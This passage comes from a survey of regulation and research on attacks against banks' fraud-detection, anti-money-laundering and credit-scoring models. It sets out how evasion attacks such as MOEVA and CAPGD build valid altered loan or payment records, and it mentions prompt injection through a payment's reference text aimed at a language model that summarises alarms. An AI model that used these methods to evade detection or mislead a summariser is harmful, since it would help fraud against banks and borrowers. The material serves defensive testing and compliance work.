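SR 26-2 also replaced more specialised documents. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new text. Both kinds of model now come under the same general guidance as a bank's other conventional models. The guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving", and the agencies leave each bank to decide how to govern them.

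### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly closed that gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners, the staff who inspect banks. The name follows Executive Order 14434, the September order that also changed NIST's terminology. In this usage, even a small decision-tree model is a super intelligence, so the term doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

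Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework shows what examiners may consider when they evaluate a bank's systems. For that reason, banks will probably read the framework closely anyway.

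Of the framework's sixteen components, cybersecurity is the most closely related to deliberate attacks. According to Morrison Foerster, security controls may cover "data and model integrity", along with access, secure development, monitoring and recovery from incidents. Integrity could cover poisoned training data and altered model files, but an intact model can still misclassify a carefully chosen payment. The firm also reports that a bank may treat an agent's permissions and access to tools as part of the "attack surface", the set of points where an attacker could get in. This fits the advice from Vassilev and colleagues on limiting the damage from prompt injection.

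The data governance component covers the quality and origin of data and who can access it. It also covers data the system creates, such as prompts, logs and feedback. Feedback deserves particular attention in a bank because analysts' decisions on alarms may become training labels. A criminal who can get alarms dismissed, perhaps by supplying convincing false documents, would then also be training the next model to ignore similar cases.

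The framework bases the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing on how material the use is. Its performance monitoring component is more directly relevant to attacks, because it covers rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. A successful attack on a fraud model can be such an event. As part of operational resilience, banks may also plan for outside agents that reach them through ordinary customer channels. An attacker could use such an agent to submit loan applications far faster than a person could.

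The framework's way of ranking risk may be its most useful idea for threat modelling. The OCC suggests classifying a system by its potential consequences, its independence and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, an old logistic regression that approves loans automatically may need more protection than a newer model whose output an analyst always checks.

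### Which document covers which model

The OCC states in its first footnote that the principles in Bulletin 2026-13 apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is "more applicable to generative and agentic SI". Most fraud detection, anti-money-laundering and credit scoring models are conventional, so they fall mainly under the bulletin. The table follows one suspicious payment through a bank that uses three kinds of system.

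| Part of the system | Possible attack | Main OCC guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that stops payments above a limit | Splitting one payment into several smaller ones | None specific to models |
| Gradient-boosted trees that score the payment | Choosing an amount and shop that lower the score | Bulletin 2026-13 |
| Language model that summarises alarms for an analyst | Hiding an instruction in the payment's reference text | Examiner framework |

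Only the last row leads to a document with a cybersecurity component. The guidance mentions attackers for the model that writes summaries but not for the model that decides whether the payment goes through. This is odd because the fraudster earns money by getting past the payment model and may gain little from misleading the one that writes summaries.

The split is less strict than it appears in the table. The framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems but not limited to them, and the OCC names credit decisions, payments and fraud detection among the uses that examiners may evaluate with it. Its definition of super intelligence also includes conventional models. An examiner could therefore ask about the data and model integrity of a tree-based fraud detector. A bank has good reason to prepare for such questions, because criminals with stolen cards will try to evade its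 fraud detector whichever bulletin covers the model.

Some systems are hard to classify because SR 26-2 does not define "generative". PRAGMA, the transformer trained on banking events, belongs to the same family of neural networks as language models, but its developers use it for credit and fraud scores. A bank with a model like this would do well to record how it classified the model and apply the security parts of the framework either way.

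In April the OCC said nothing about attackers, though it knew that criminals were using AI. In May 2026 its regular report on risks to banks warned that AI was "significantly transforming" cyber threats and making fraud easier, according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). But that warning concerned criminals who use AI as a tool, so an institution could respond with better staff training and stronger network security and still leave its fraud model untested.

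### The Treasury's report and the 230 control objectives

The US Treasury addressed attacks on models more directly in a March 2024 report on AI-specific cybersecurity risks in financial services, based on 42 interviews with financial companies, technology suppliers and others. The report listed four threats to AI systems: data poisoning, data leakage during inference, evasion and model extraction. This list matches the main attacks on predictive models in NIST's taxonomy fairly well, since data leakage during inference overlaps with membership inference. The report imposed no requirements and did not prescribe tests.

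The Treasury also described a gap between large and small institutions. Large banks have enough records of past fraud to train their own models, while small ones depend more on suppliers and on data that other firms share. The Treasury found that firms shared too little fraud data. This also affects defence against evasion, because a gang that learns how to get past one bank's detector can try the same method at another bank that may not have heard about the first attack.

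One of the Treasury's suggestions was to adapt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, to the financial sector. The result appeared on 19 February 2026 as the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, along with an industry council and the Cyber Risk Institute, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's guide to the document, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. KPMG describes the institute as a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations.

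The framework keeps NIST's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It adds 230 control objectives specific to finance under these functions (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026). A control objective is a result that the institution should achieve by means it chooses. The objectives cover governance, data, model development, validation, monitoring, suppliers and consumer protection. The framework is voluntary, and institutions can scale the work to their size. A companion guide of about 400 pages gives examples of evidence that an institution could use to show it meets the objectives.

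This makes it the most practical of the federal documents for anyone who has to prove that work was done. The industry council behind it called it "an operationalization" of NIST's framework, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. NIST's framework lists adversarial examples (inputs altered for evasion), data poisoning and theft of models or training data as common security concerns, and includes an item under "measure" on evaluating and documenting a system's security and resilience. It therefore already covers the main attacks on a fraud or credit model.

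A policy stating that a bank protects its models against poisoning is weak evidence that it does. Better evidence would include a log of everyone who changed training labels and the results of an experiment in which testers added mislabelled payments to a copy of the data, retrained the model and measured how many frauds it then missed. For evasion, the bank could keep the altered records from its tests, a list of the features testers were allowed to change, and the model's recall before and after the alterations. A reviewer could then repeat the test on the next version of the model.

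When testing robustness, the bank should separate accidental errors from deliberate ones. A credit model may cope well with missing fields and typing mistakes but fail when an applicant chooses the combination of stated income and loan term that the model scores most favourably. Such a model would pass a test that adds random errors but fail one that searches for the best combination, so the bank needs to state in its evidence which kind of test it ran.

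The framework may already be out of date in one respect, because it came out two months before the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. An institution that uses the 230 objectives to organise its work should check whether any objective relies on SR 11-7, especially on passages that SR 26-2 dropped.

### Industry papers and state rules

Before the Treasury's framework, banks' most specific source of guidance was the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), an industry group whose members share information about cyber threats. In February 2024 it published six papers on AI, including one on adversarial AI frameworks that covered types of attack, current threats and possible controls. That paper deals mainly with generative AI, so it is a better starting point for a bank's chatbot than for its card-fraud detector. A later FS-ISAC paper focused on deepfakes, which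 can fool staff and identity checks. Both papers are industry advice and have no legal force.

FS-ISAC's greater value for threat modelling may be the information its members exchange. A single bank sees only the payments that reach it, and cannot tell whether a run of small purchases is a coincidence or an attacker testing its model. If several members report the same pattern in the same week, a deliberate attack is much more likely.

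State regulators also issue guidance, and in New York part of it is binding. On 16 October 2024 the New York Department of Financial Services sent a letter on AI to the companies it regulates under its cybersecurity rule, known as Part 500. The letter created no new requirements but explained how the department applies the existing rule. Part 500 requires companies to assess their cyber risks, and the letter told them to include their own and their suppliers' use of AI in that assessment.

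The department described four risks: deception with AI, such as cloned voices; cyberattacks that AI makes stronger; theft of the large amounts of private data that AI systems hold; and weaknesses at suppliers. It did not include the risk that a borrower or fraudster could mislead a model with a false but valid-looking record. Its closest advice on defending models is to consider monitoring for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract private information. This monitoring would help against some privacy attacks and might also catch a person trying to copy a credit model.

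State supervisors also published an examination playbook in September 2026, so a lender with a state licence may face questions about AI from examiners who have no connection with the OCC. Lowenstein Sandler expects state regulators to look to the Treasury's framework for signs of good practice, even if federal oversight is becoming less aggressive. If a lender ignores the framework's 230 objectives because they are voluntary, a state examiner may later judge it against them.

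### The dispute over flexibility

Federal regulators have deliberately chosen flexible guidance. In testimony to the Senate banking committee in February 2026, Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould said the OCC was returning to "examiner judgment, not arbitrary checklists". He wanted examiners to concentrate on problems that materially affect a bank's safety (Gould, 2026). The FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* (2026) similarly presents the revised guidance as a way to fit model risk management to each bank's size, complexity and risks.

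Banks had complained about the old approach. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance supplier's site, describes validation teams applying fixed annual reviews to models that updated in real time. It also quotes Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, as saying that the old guidance "created a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and made it harder for banks to innovate. This complaint has some force for fraud models, because attackers have months to use a new attack if a team must wait for a scheduled review before changing its detector.

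Flexibility also suits the subject because, if regulators prescribed a fixed set of attacks, banks would tune their models to withstand those and could remain open to others. The defences that Vassilev and colleagues reviewed often failed against attacks designed specifically for them. A list that suited card payments would also be wrong for systems that detect money laundering, whose attackers work quite differently.

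American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, particularly agentic AI, for themselves. The OCC's November framework addresses some of these concerns for its own examiners but doesn't tell banks what would be enough. In April, the agencies said they planned to ask for comments on model risk management and banks' use of AI.

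Banks can resolve uncertainty about ordinary model errors more easily than uncertainty about attacks. If a credit model relies on a bad assumption, the bank eventually sees the losses and can trace them. But when fraudsters learn to evade a model, the resulting losses look like normal fraud, and money laundering that evades detection causes the bank no visible losses. A bank that never tests for evasion may therefore conclude from its own records that it has no problem, and SR 26-2 contains nothing to counter that conclusion when a manager decides what to fund.

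There are strong reasons to give banks flexibility over which tests they run, but those reasons do not explain why the guidance omits attackers. The agencies could add deliberate manipulation to their list of reasons a model may stop performing as expected and still leave all testing decisions to banks. Banks and researchers could propose this in response to the planned request for comments. In the meantime, a bank can make the same addition to its own policy.

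## Rules and guidance in Europe, Britain, Asia and international bodies

Unlike the American guidance on model risk, European law explicitly mentions attacks on machine-learning models. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, places strict duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and Article 15 covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Many credit models will have to comply with Article 15, but most fraud detectors and money-laundering monitors will not. The EU's law on digital resilience and the guidance of national supervisors still apply to those systems.

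### What Article 15 requires

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Developers need measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components that go into a model), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model itself.

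Those last two words leave a lot to judgement, and a threat model is a natural place to explain it. A lender might decide that it needs few defences against model extraction because applicants see only a decision and cannot apply often. If the lender writes this reasoning down, a regulator can check it.

The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is therefore the provider. If the bank buys a model, the supplier has to meet Article 15, and the bank should ask for evidence that it does.

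Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers errors and faults in a separate paragraph from attacks. Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for both, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that a model's output can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons. A supplier's robustness report may therefore cover only missing fields and shifts in the data, and leave out attacks. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not specifically require them to give its accuracy under attack, so a bank would have to request that figure.

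It is less clear whether the duty extends to a loan applicant who overstates their income. The lender invited the application, so the applicant may not count as an "unauthorised third party", and a model that approves a loan based on a false income of €60,000 may be scoring that figure correctly. Someone who submits dozens of combinations of income and loan term until one passes fits the wording better, because they are exploiting a weakness in the model. A lender's threat model should include both cases, since either can result in a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

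### Credit scoring is covered, but fraud detection is not

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score. It excludes systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud", in the wording given by Leaseurope, a leasing industry body. Some commentators miss this exception, including RiskTemplate, which describes fraud and money-laundering systems as generally high-risk under Annex III.

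Part of the confusion may come from neighbouring rules, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain. AI that a public authority uses to flag possible fraud in applications for sickness benefits is high-risk. Point 5(c), on life and health insurance, also has no fraud exception. Neither rule applies to a bank's card-fraud detector.

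Money-laundering monitors fall outside point 5(b) unless they also assess creditworthiness. The exception for financial fraud detection does not apply to them, because the European Commission does not treat laundering as financial fraud. A bank that linked its monitor to its credit model and intended to use the combination for lending decisions could bring the monitor within the rule.

Article 15 therefore applies to only one of the three model types, credit scoring. Annex III addresses harm to the people a system assesses. A bad credit score can shut someone out of a mortgage or a phone contract, and the Commission cites discrimination as a particular concern. The bank's own losses from fraud do not affect the classification, so fraud detectors are left out even though card fraudsters have an obvious reason to attack them.

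#### The limits of the credit category

The draft guidelines exclude several kinds of credit system from point 5(b). The point applies to natural persons, so it does not cover models that score only companies. It also does not cover systems that only set prices, value collateral, monitor existing loans or calculate the bank's capital requirements. A system that combines credit assessment with pricing is high-risk, and a credit bureau's scoring system can be too, even though another company makes the lending decision.

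The Commission also distinguishes essential services, such as ordinary consumer loans and mortgages, from non-essential ones, such as premium credit cards, loans for leisure or travel, and credit for leveraged trading. A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk category must show that its system is solely for non-essential services. Attackers have no reason to avoid those services. Someone who plans to borrow money and disappear may prefer a travel loan to a mortgage because it is smaller and probably quicker to obtain, but Article 15 would not apply to a model used only for travel loans.

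The fraud exception also means that an attacker may have to defeat systems that face different requirements. Suppose an applicant alters a bank statement to support a false income. The lender uses one system to check for forged documents, then sends the stated income to its credit model. The Commission gives forged-document detection as a typical example of the exception, provided that detecting fraud is the system's main purpose, and the exception still applies if the result later feeds into the credit assessment. The credit model, as a high-risk system, must therefore meet Article 15, but the document checker need not. A lender that tests only the credit model could miss the weakest point in its process.

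It is harder to tell whether a bank has one system or two when a shared model such as PRAGMA supports both credit and fraud scores. Under the draft guidelines, providers and the market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act must decide this case by case, based on components, purposes, inputs and outputs. The Commission treats a system as high-risk if credit assessment is one of its purposes, even if it has others. A bank that wants to rely on the fraud exception should therefore record where its fraud system ends and its credit system begins.

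These interpretations come from a draft of May 2026. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. The exception for fraud detection has a firmer basis because it is in the Act itself.

### Later dates and older models

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the supporting standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

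Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a credit-scoring model already in service before the rules apply does not need to comply unless its design changes significantly. The Commission would take account of what existing banking rules count as a material change to such a model. Routine retraining might not count as a significant change, in which case a lender could keep using a model from 2026 for years without meeting Article 15.

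This gives lenders a reason to delay redesigning a weak model, because the full set of duties would apply to the new version. It also means a bank should not schedule its first evasion test around the December 2027 date. Applicants can already probe the model, and they may have had years to learn which answers lead to approval.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

Article 15 describes outcomes but gives no test method. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to fill in the details. A high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the Act's requirements that the standard covers. This presumption makes such a standard more useful to a lender than the voluntary ETSI and ISO/IEC documents.

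The work is well behind schedule. The European Parliament reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one harmonised standard, on quality management, while the rest were still under development.

The draft cybersecurity standard is prEN 18282. Its public enquiry has an end date of 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. CEN and CENELEC have decided that they may skip the usual formal vote on certain AI standards if the enquiry goes well, and would then deal with comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a bank used the enquiry to point out a problem with financial data, the first edition might not fix it.

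The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), follows Article 15 closely. It has sections on data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. It also sets requirements for poisoning tests, adversarial tests, confidentiality tests and red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. For adversarial tests, it separately covers choosing relevant attacks, designing the test and stating what the attacker knows. Another section covers acceptance criteria.

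A bank could use much of this structure now. The draft covers high-risk systems but can also be applied to others, so a fraud team could organise its tests in the same way as the credit team. The draft allows alternatives where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies them in its technical documentation. This flexibility matters for gradient-boosted trees, because many published defences assume a neural network.

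The draft's definition of an adversarial example fits financial data badly. It describes an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input", and the draft illustrates this with noise added to an image. A fraudster's payment need not be a slightly altered version of a typical one. An applicant might raise their stated income by half and still produce a valid application, while a tiny change to the monthly instalment could make the record impossible. A test limited to small numerical changes would allow the impossible record and exclude the realistic one.

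CEN-CENELEC's separate definition of model evasion is more useful because it covers attacks that alter a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. A lender should base its tests on that definition, then add its own list of attacker-controlled features and feasibility constraints.

### Resilience testing under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks and most other financial companies in the EU. It requires them to manage the risks from their information and communication technology, including technology from suppliers. It covers the systems used for fraud detection and money-laundering monitoring, regardless of how the AI Act categorises them.

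Articles 24 and 25 set the basic testing rules, which apply to financial entities generally, in proportion to their size and risks, as the Austrian supervisor, the FMA, explains in *DORA*. Article 25 lists examples such as vulnerability scans, source-code reviews, scenario-based tests and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. None of these is specific to machine-learning models, although a bank could easily build a scenario around evasion.

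Selected institutions must also carry out threat-led penetration tests, which the FMA describes as imitating the methods of real attackers who threaten the institution. Article 26, which Springlex reproduces, requires one at least every three years, though a supervisor can change the frequency. Each test must cover several or all critical or important functions and run on the live systems that support them. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025) explains how to carry out these tests at the largest banks in the euro area.

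A test like this can include a model, because Article 26 defines its scope by function rather than by technology. If a bank's payment service is critical and a fraud model decides which payments go through, that model is one of the systems supporting the service. But testers could examine the service thoroughly without trying to evade the model. They might steal an employee's password, reach the payment server and show that they could send money. That would reveal a serious weakness, but the bank would learn nothing about the fraud model's recall under attack.

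The bank therefore has to make the model an explicit target. To test a card-fraud detector, testers could make small real purchases with cards the bank issued for the test, changing only the amount, shop and time. This would show how the whole system behaves, including its rules and investigators. Testers should still run poisoning tests on a copy of the training data, because false labels on a live system could damage the next version of the model.

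Systems that monitor for money laundering are harder to test live because artificial transfers could trigger alerts that take up analysts' time or lead to reports to the authorities, and a convincing scheme might need months of account history. A bank could instead insert test records into a copy of the system and use the live exercise to examine who can change the system's data, rules and thresholds.

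The three-year interval is also long for fraud, where attackers can change their methods within weeks. A bank could use the large exercise to check its whole defence and run smaller evasion tests whenever it changes the model.

#### Germany's guidance on AI systems

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has linked DORA more directly to attacks on models. Its guidance, issued on 18 December 2025, is aimed particularly at banks under EU capital rules and large insurers, Regulation Tomorrow reports. The guidance is non-binding, according to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), but it explains how to meet binding duties.

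BaFin treats AI systems as ICT systems whatever their purpose, including the fraud and money-laundering models that the AI Act mostly leaves out. PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* lists manipulated training data, backdoors and adversarial attacks among BaFin's concerns. QA Financial reports that BaFin also pointed to simulated poisoning and evasion attacks and to penetration tests for AI-specific weaknesses.

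For a German bank, the supervisor's guidance is a more useful argument for testing a fraud detector than Article 15, because it describes evasion as part of ICT risk and a manager can no longer dismiss it as an academic concern. The bank must still choose which features testers may change and how much lost recall it can accept.

### Britain, Asia and the international bodies

Central banks' recent warnings about AI have often concerned its use in cyberattacks rather than attacks on AI models themselves. On 7 July 2026 the Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, each published a report on the subject. Both expected advanced AI models to help attackers, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). The board warned that attackers could find and exploit vulnerabilities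 with greater speed, scale and sophistication. An intruder who broke in this way might poison a model's training data, but an attacker can evade a fraud detector without breaking in.

Britain's main guidance on model risk is SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to reduce model risk. Security is not one of the five, but a bank could include evasion tests in validation and limit the use of a vulnerable model to reduce risk.

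The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to financial institutions generally and cover AI systems from development to monitoring, so they could address attacks on fraud, money-laundering and credit models. In Hong Kong, a November 2024 circular from the Securities and Futures Commission covers generative language models at the firms it licenses, such as brokers and fund managers. The circular is more relevant to prompt injection in a research assistant than to evasion of a bank's payment model.

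In August 2025, a committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India published 26 non-binding recommendations on responsible AI. They include red-teaming AI systems, which could give Indian banks a reason to fund adversarial tests.

International documents apply less directly to a bank's daily work. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's September 2025 statement on AI and cybersecurity sets no regulatory expectations, and papers from the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements mainly address authorities and researchers. These documents can help a bank explain why AI security matters, but a testing team will need more specific guidance.

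The European documents give such a team more to work with:

| Document | Models covered | Attacks named | Binding? | Test required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems, including most credit scoring of individuals | Data and model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | No specific test |
| prEN 18282 | High-risk systems; optional for others | The same attacks, plus threats to generative AI | No, a draft | Yes, for companies that follow it |
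| DORA, Articles 24 and 25 | Any model within a financial company's ICT systems | None specific to models | Yes | Yes, but not of models specifically |
| DORA, Article 26 | Models that support critical or important functions | None specific to models | Yes, for selected institutions | Yes, at least every three years, but not of models specifically |
| BaFin guidance | AI systems for any purpose | Poisoning, backdoors, evasion | No | No, but it points to simulated attacks |

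## Experiments on evading fraud and credit models

To test a model against evasion, a bank needs altered records that someone could actually submit. Researchers have generated such records for several years, mostly for credit models, with success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what each experiment allowed the attacker to change, see and spend.

### Building a valid attacked record

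The usual method starts with a record that the model rejects, such as a loan application that it scores as too risky. A program then repeats four steps:

1. Propose a change that should lower the risk score.
2. Cancel any part of the change that affects a feature the attacker doesn't control.
3. Repair the record so that it meets the feasibility constraints.
4. Query the model with the repaired record, and stop if the model accepts it.

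One round of changes looks like this as a formula:

$$x_{k+1} = R\big(P(x_k + m \odot \Delta_k)\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the record after $k$ rounds and $\Delta_k$ is the proposed change. The mask $m$ is one for each feature the attacker controls and zero for the rest, so multiplying by it removes forbidden changes. $P$ pulls the record back if it has moved too far from the original, and $R$ makes the repair.

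Loan instalments show why the repair matters. For a loan of $L$ with a monthly interest rate $r$ and a term of $T$ months, the instalment is

$$I = \frac{L\,r(1+r)^T}{(1+r)^T-1}.$$

Suppose an applicant asks for \$10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month. The instalment is \$332.14, and the model rejects the application. The program proposes cutting the loan to \$8,000 and the instalment to \$200, which it can do because the instalment is a separate column in the data. An \$8,000 loan on these terms has an instalment of \$265.71, so the repair step keeps the new loan amount and recomputes the instalment. If the model still rejects the application, the program continues from the repaired record.

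*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the instalment in this way after every step. If a program did this only at the end, it might find a record that the model accepts, but the repair could then raise the instalment and make the model reject the record again.

These experiments can overcount successful attacks because they assume that a borrower who defaulted on the original loan would also default on the altered one. That is reasonable if the borrower only lies about their income, because their real finances stay the same. But somebody who could not repay \$10,000 might be able to repay \$8,000, so approving the smaller loan may be the right decision. A lender running its own test should count false statements separately from real changes to the loan.

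### Early tests on credit and banking systems

In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues attacked a system that BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg used to approve overdrafts. The system had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. Its model was a random forest, a set of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the data and then vote. The model used 46 features, and the attacker could change 16 of them.

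An existing attack on decision trees reversed the model's decision in 75% of cases, but every altered record broke a constraint, so its real success rate was zero. The researchers then wrote their own attack, CoEvA2, which found valid attacks for 8.45% of the overdrafts. CoEvA2 is an evolutionary search that makes many altered copies of a request, keeps the best ones, then combines and alters those. It also favours larger overdrafts, which expose the bank to larger losses.

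These results apply better to a bank testing its own system than to a customer trying to evade it. The search produced about 13,000 valid altered requests, but a customer could submit very few before somebody noticed. The bank's feature list is confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether a customer could change all 16 features in practice.

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, found a different problem, which arises when bad cases are rare. They tested three attacks from a public software library. These attacks stop when the fraud score falls below 0.5, but fraud models often use a much lower threshold. Their test model, built from 1,000 German loan applications, rejected anything that scored above 0.192, so the attacks stopped at records that the model still rejected, and none succeeded.

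Once the researchers gave them the correct threshold, all three attacks succeeded on all 82 risky applications that the model had caught. They still succeeded after the researchers added repairs and protected four fields, including age and credit history, which left the attacker free to change the other 16. One successful attack changed only the status of the applicant's current account, which cut the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. A bank that holds the account could easily check that field.

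The same team also made the attacks avoid fields that human investigators usually check, which reduced changes to those fields from 592 to 214 for one attack. Avoiding those fields makes sense for loans that a person reviews, but matters less for card payments, because investigators see so few of them.

Other early work attacked banks' payment-fraud detectors. Carminati, Polino and colleagues built a tool that disguises frauds as a customer's normal behaviour and tested it on data from one of Italy's largest banks (*Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, 2018). Follow-up work in 2020 tested several detectors on two real bank datasets. Depending on the detector, 60% to 100% of attacks succeeded. Extra knowledge of the detector helped the attacker little unless it was complete, so keeping some details of a model secret may offer less protection than a bank would expect.

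This early work assumed that malware on the victim's device lets the attacker read past transactions. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) points out that infecting a device is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, which limits how many attacks a gang can carry out. The malware also wouldn't reveal the recent history of a shop's payment terminal, which some detectors use.

In a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Biarese adapted five more attacks to bank payments. Four used the model's gradient, the direction of change that moves its score fastest, and they did much worse than the fifth, which used only the model's decisions. An attacker with less information can therefore be more dangerous if their method suits the data better.

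### MOEVA and CAPGD

CoEvA2 needed expert adjustment for each new system. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with a general method, MOEVA. A tester writes the constraints as formulas, and the program turns each into a penalty. For the instalment rule, the penalty is the absolute difference between the recorded instalment and the correct one. A valid record has a total penalty of zero.

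MOEVA searches for records with a low risk score, a small change from the original and no penalty. Unlike CoEvA2, it does not try to maximise the money at stake. This makes it easier to apply to other systems, but its success rate gives a \$500 loan the same weight as a \$50,000 one.

The researchers tested it on public records from the US lender Lending Club, with 19 fixed features and 10 relationships between features. They attacked 4,000 loans that the models had classified as bad. PGD, a standard attack from image research, takes repeated small steps along the gradient. C-PGD is PGD with the penalties added.

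| Attack | Model | Reversed the decision | Reversed it with a valid record |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Neural network | 22.20% | 0% |
| C-PGD | Neural network | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| MOEVA | Neural network | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Older attack on trees | Random forest | 11.86% | 0% |
| MOEVA | Random forest | 61.84% | 41.51% |

A bank that tested its model only with PGD would have found no valid attacks, although nearly every loan had one. The researchers also tried repairing the records PGD produced with a mathematical solver. The solver could make very few of them valid within the permitted distance, and the model classified those correctly.

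MOEVA's success rates are still weak evidence of what a borrower could achieve alone. Its later settings use 100 rounds of 100 new records each, or about 10,000 queries for a single loan, and each query has to return a risk score, which applicants never see. MOEVA found a valid way past the neural network for 97.48% of bad loans, but a borrower would need a copy of the model or a good substitute to do the same.

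*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduces CAPGD, a much faster method than MOEVA for attackers who know the whole model. CAPGD takes ten steps along the gradient and repairs the record after each one. It also halves its step size when progress stalls, carries part of each step over into the next, and starts from both the original record and a random one nearby. On the Lending Club models it took 1 to 5 seconds, compared with 49 to 124 for MOEVA.

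The researchers attacked only loans in the bad class, so their reported accuracy is recall on that class. CAPGD reduced it from 68.3% to 0.2% on one neural network, RLN, but only from 66.4% to 55.5% on another, STG. STG learns to ignore some features, which may have left the attacker with less to exploit, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

On the Lending Club data, a third network, TabNet, kept a recall of 30.4% under attack without the repair step, but only 6.3% with it. Removing the repair made little difference on three datasets from outside finance. It probably mattered on Lending Club because that dataset has non-linear rules, such as the instalment formula.

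The strongest version, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then uses MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. It reduced STG's recall only slightly further, to 53.6%. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies CAPGD and CAA to a newer type of model, which is pretrained on many tabular datasets.

Two limits matter for lenders. CAPGD needs a gradient, so it cannot attack tree-based models directly, while MOEVA can. The Lending Club data also cover only loans the company made, so they leave out rejected applicants, who have the strongest reason to try again with different answers.

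### Card payments with anonymised features

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report the best-known recent result on card fraud in *Foe for Fraud*. They trained a logistic regression on European card payments from September 2013, then used full knowledge of the model to alter the fraudulent payments it had caught. The attack moves every feature in a single step of the same size, in whichever direction lowers the fraud score. With a step of 2.2, recall fell from 92% to 56%.

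It is hard to say what this means for a real thief, because the publishers of the data disguised every field except the time and amount to protect customers. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to replace the other fields with 28 weighted mixtures of the originals. In one successful attack, the payment came 2.2 seconds later and its amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53, which a thief could easily arrange. But all 28 mixtures also moved by about 2.2, and no outsider can tell what those changes mean or whether any payment could produce them. The change in the mixture labelled V28 was more than six times its standard deviation of about 0.33.

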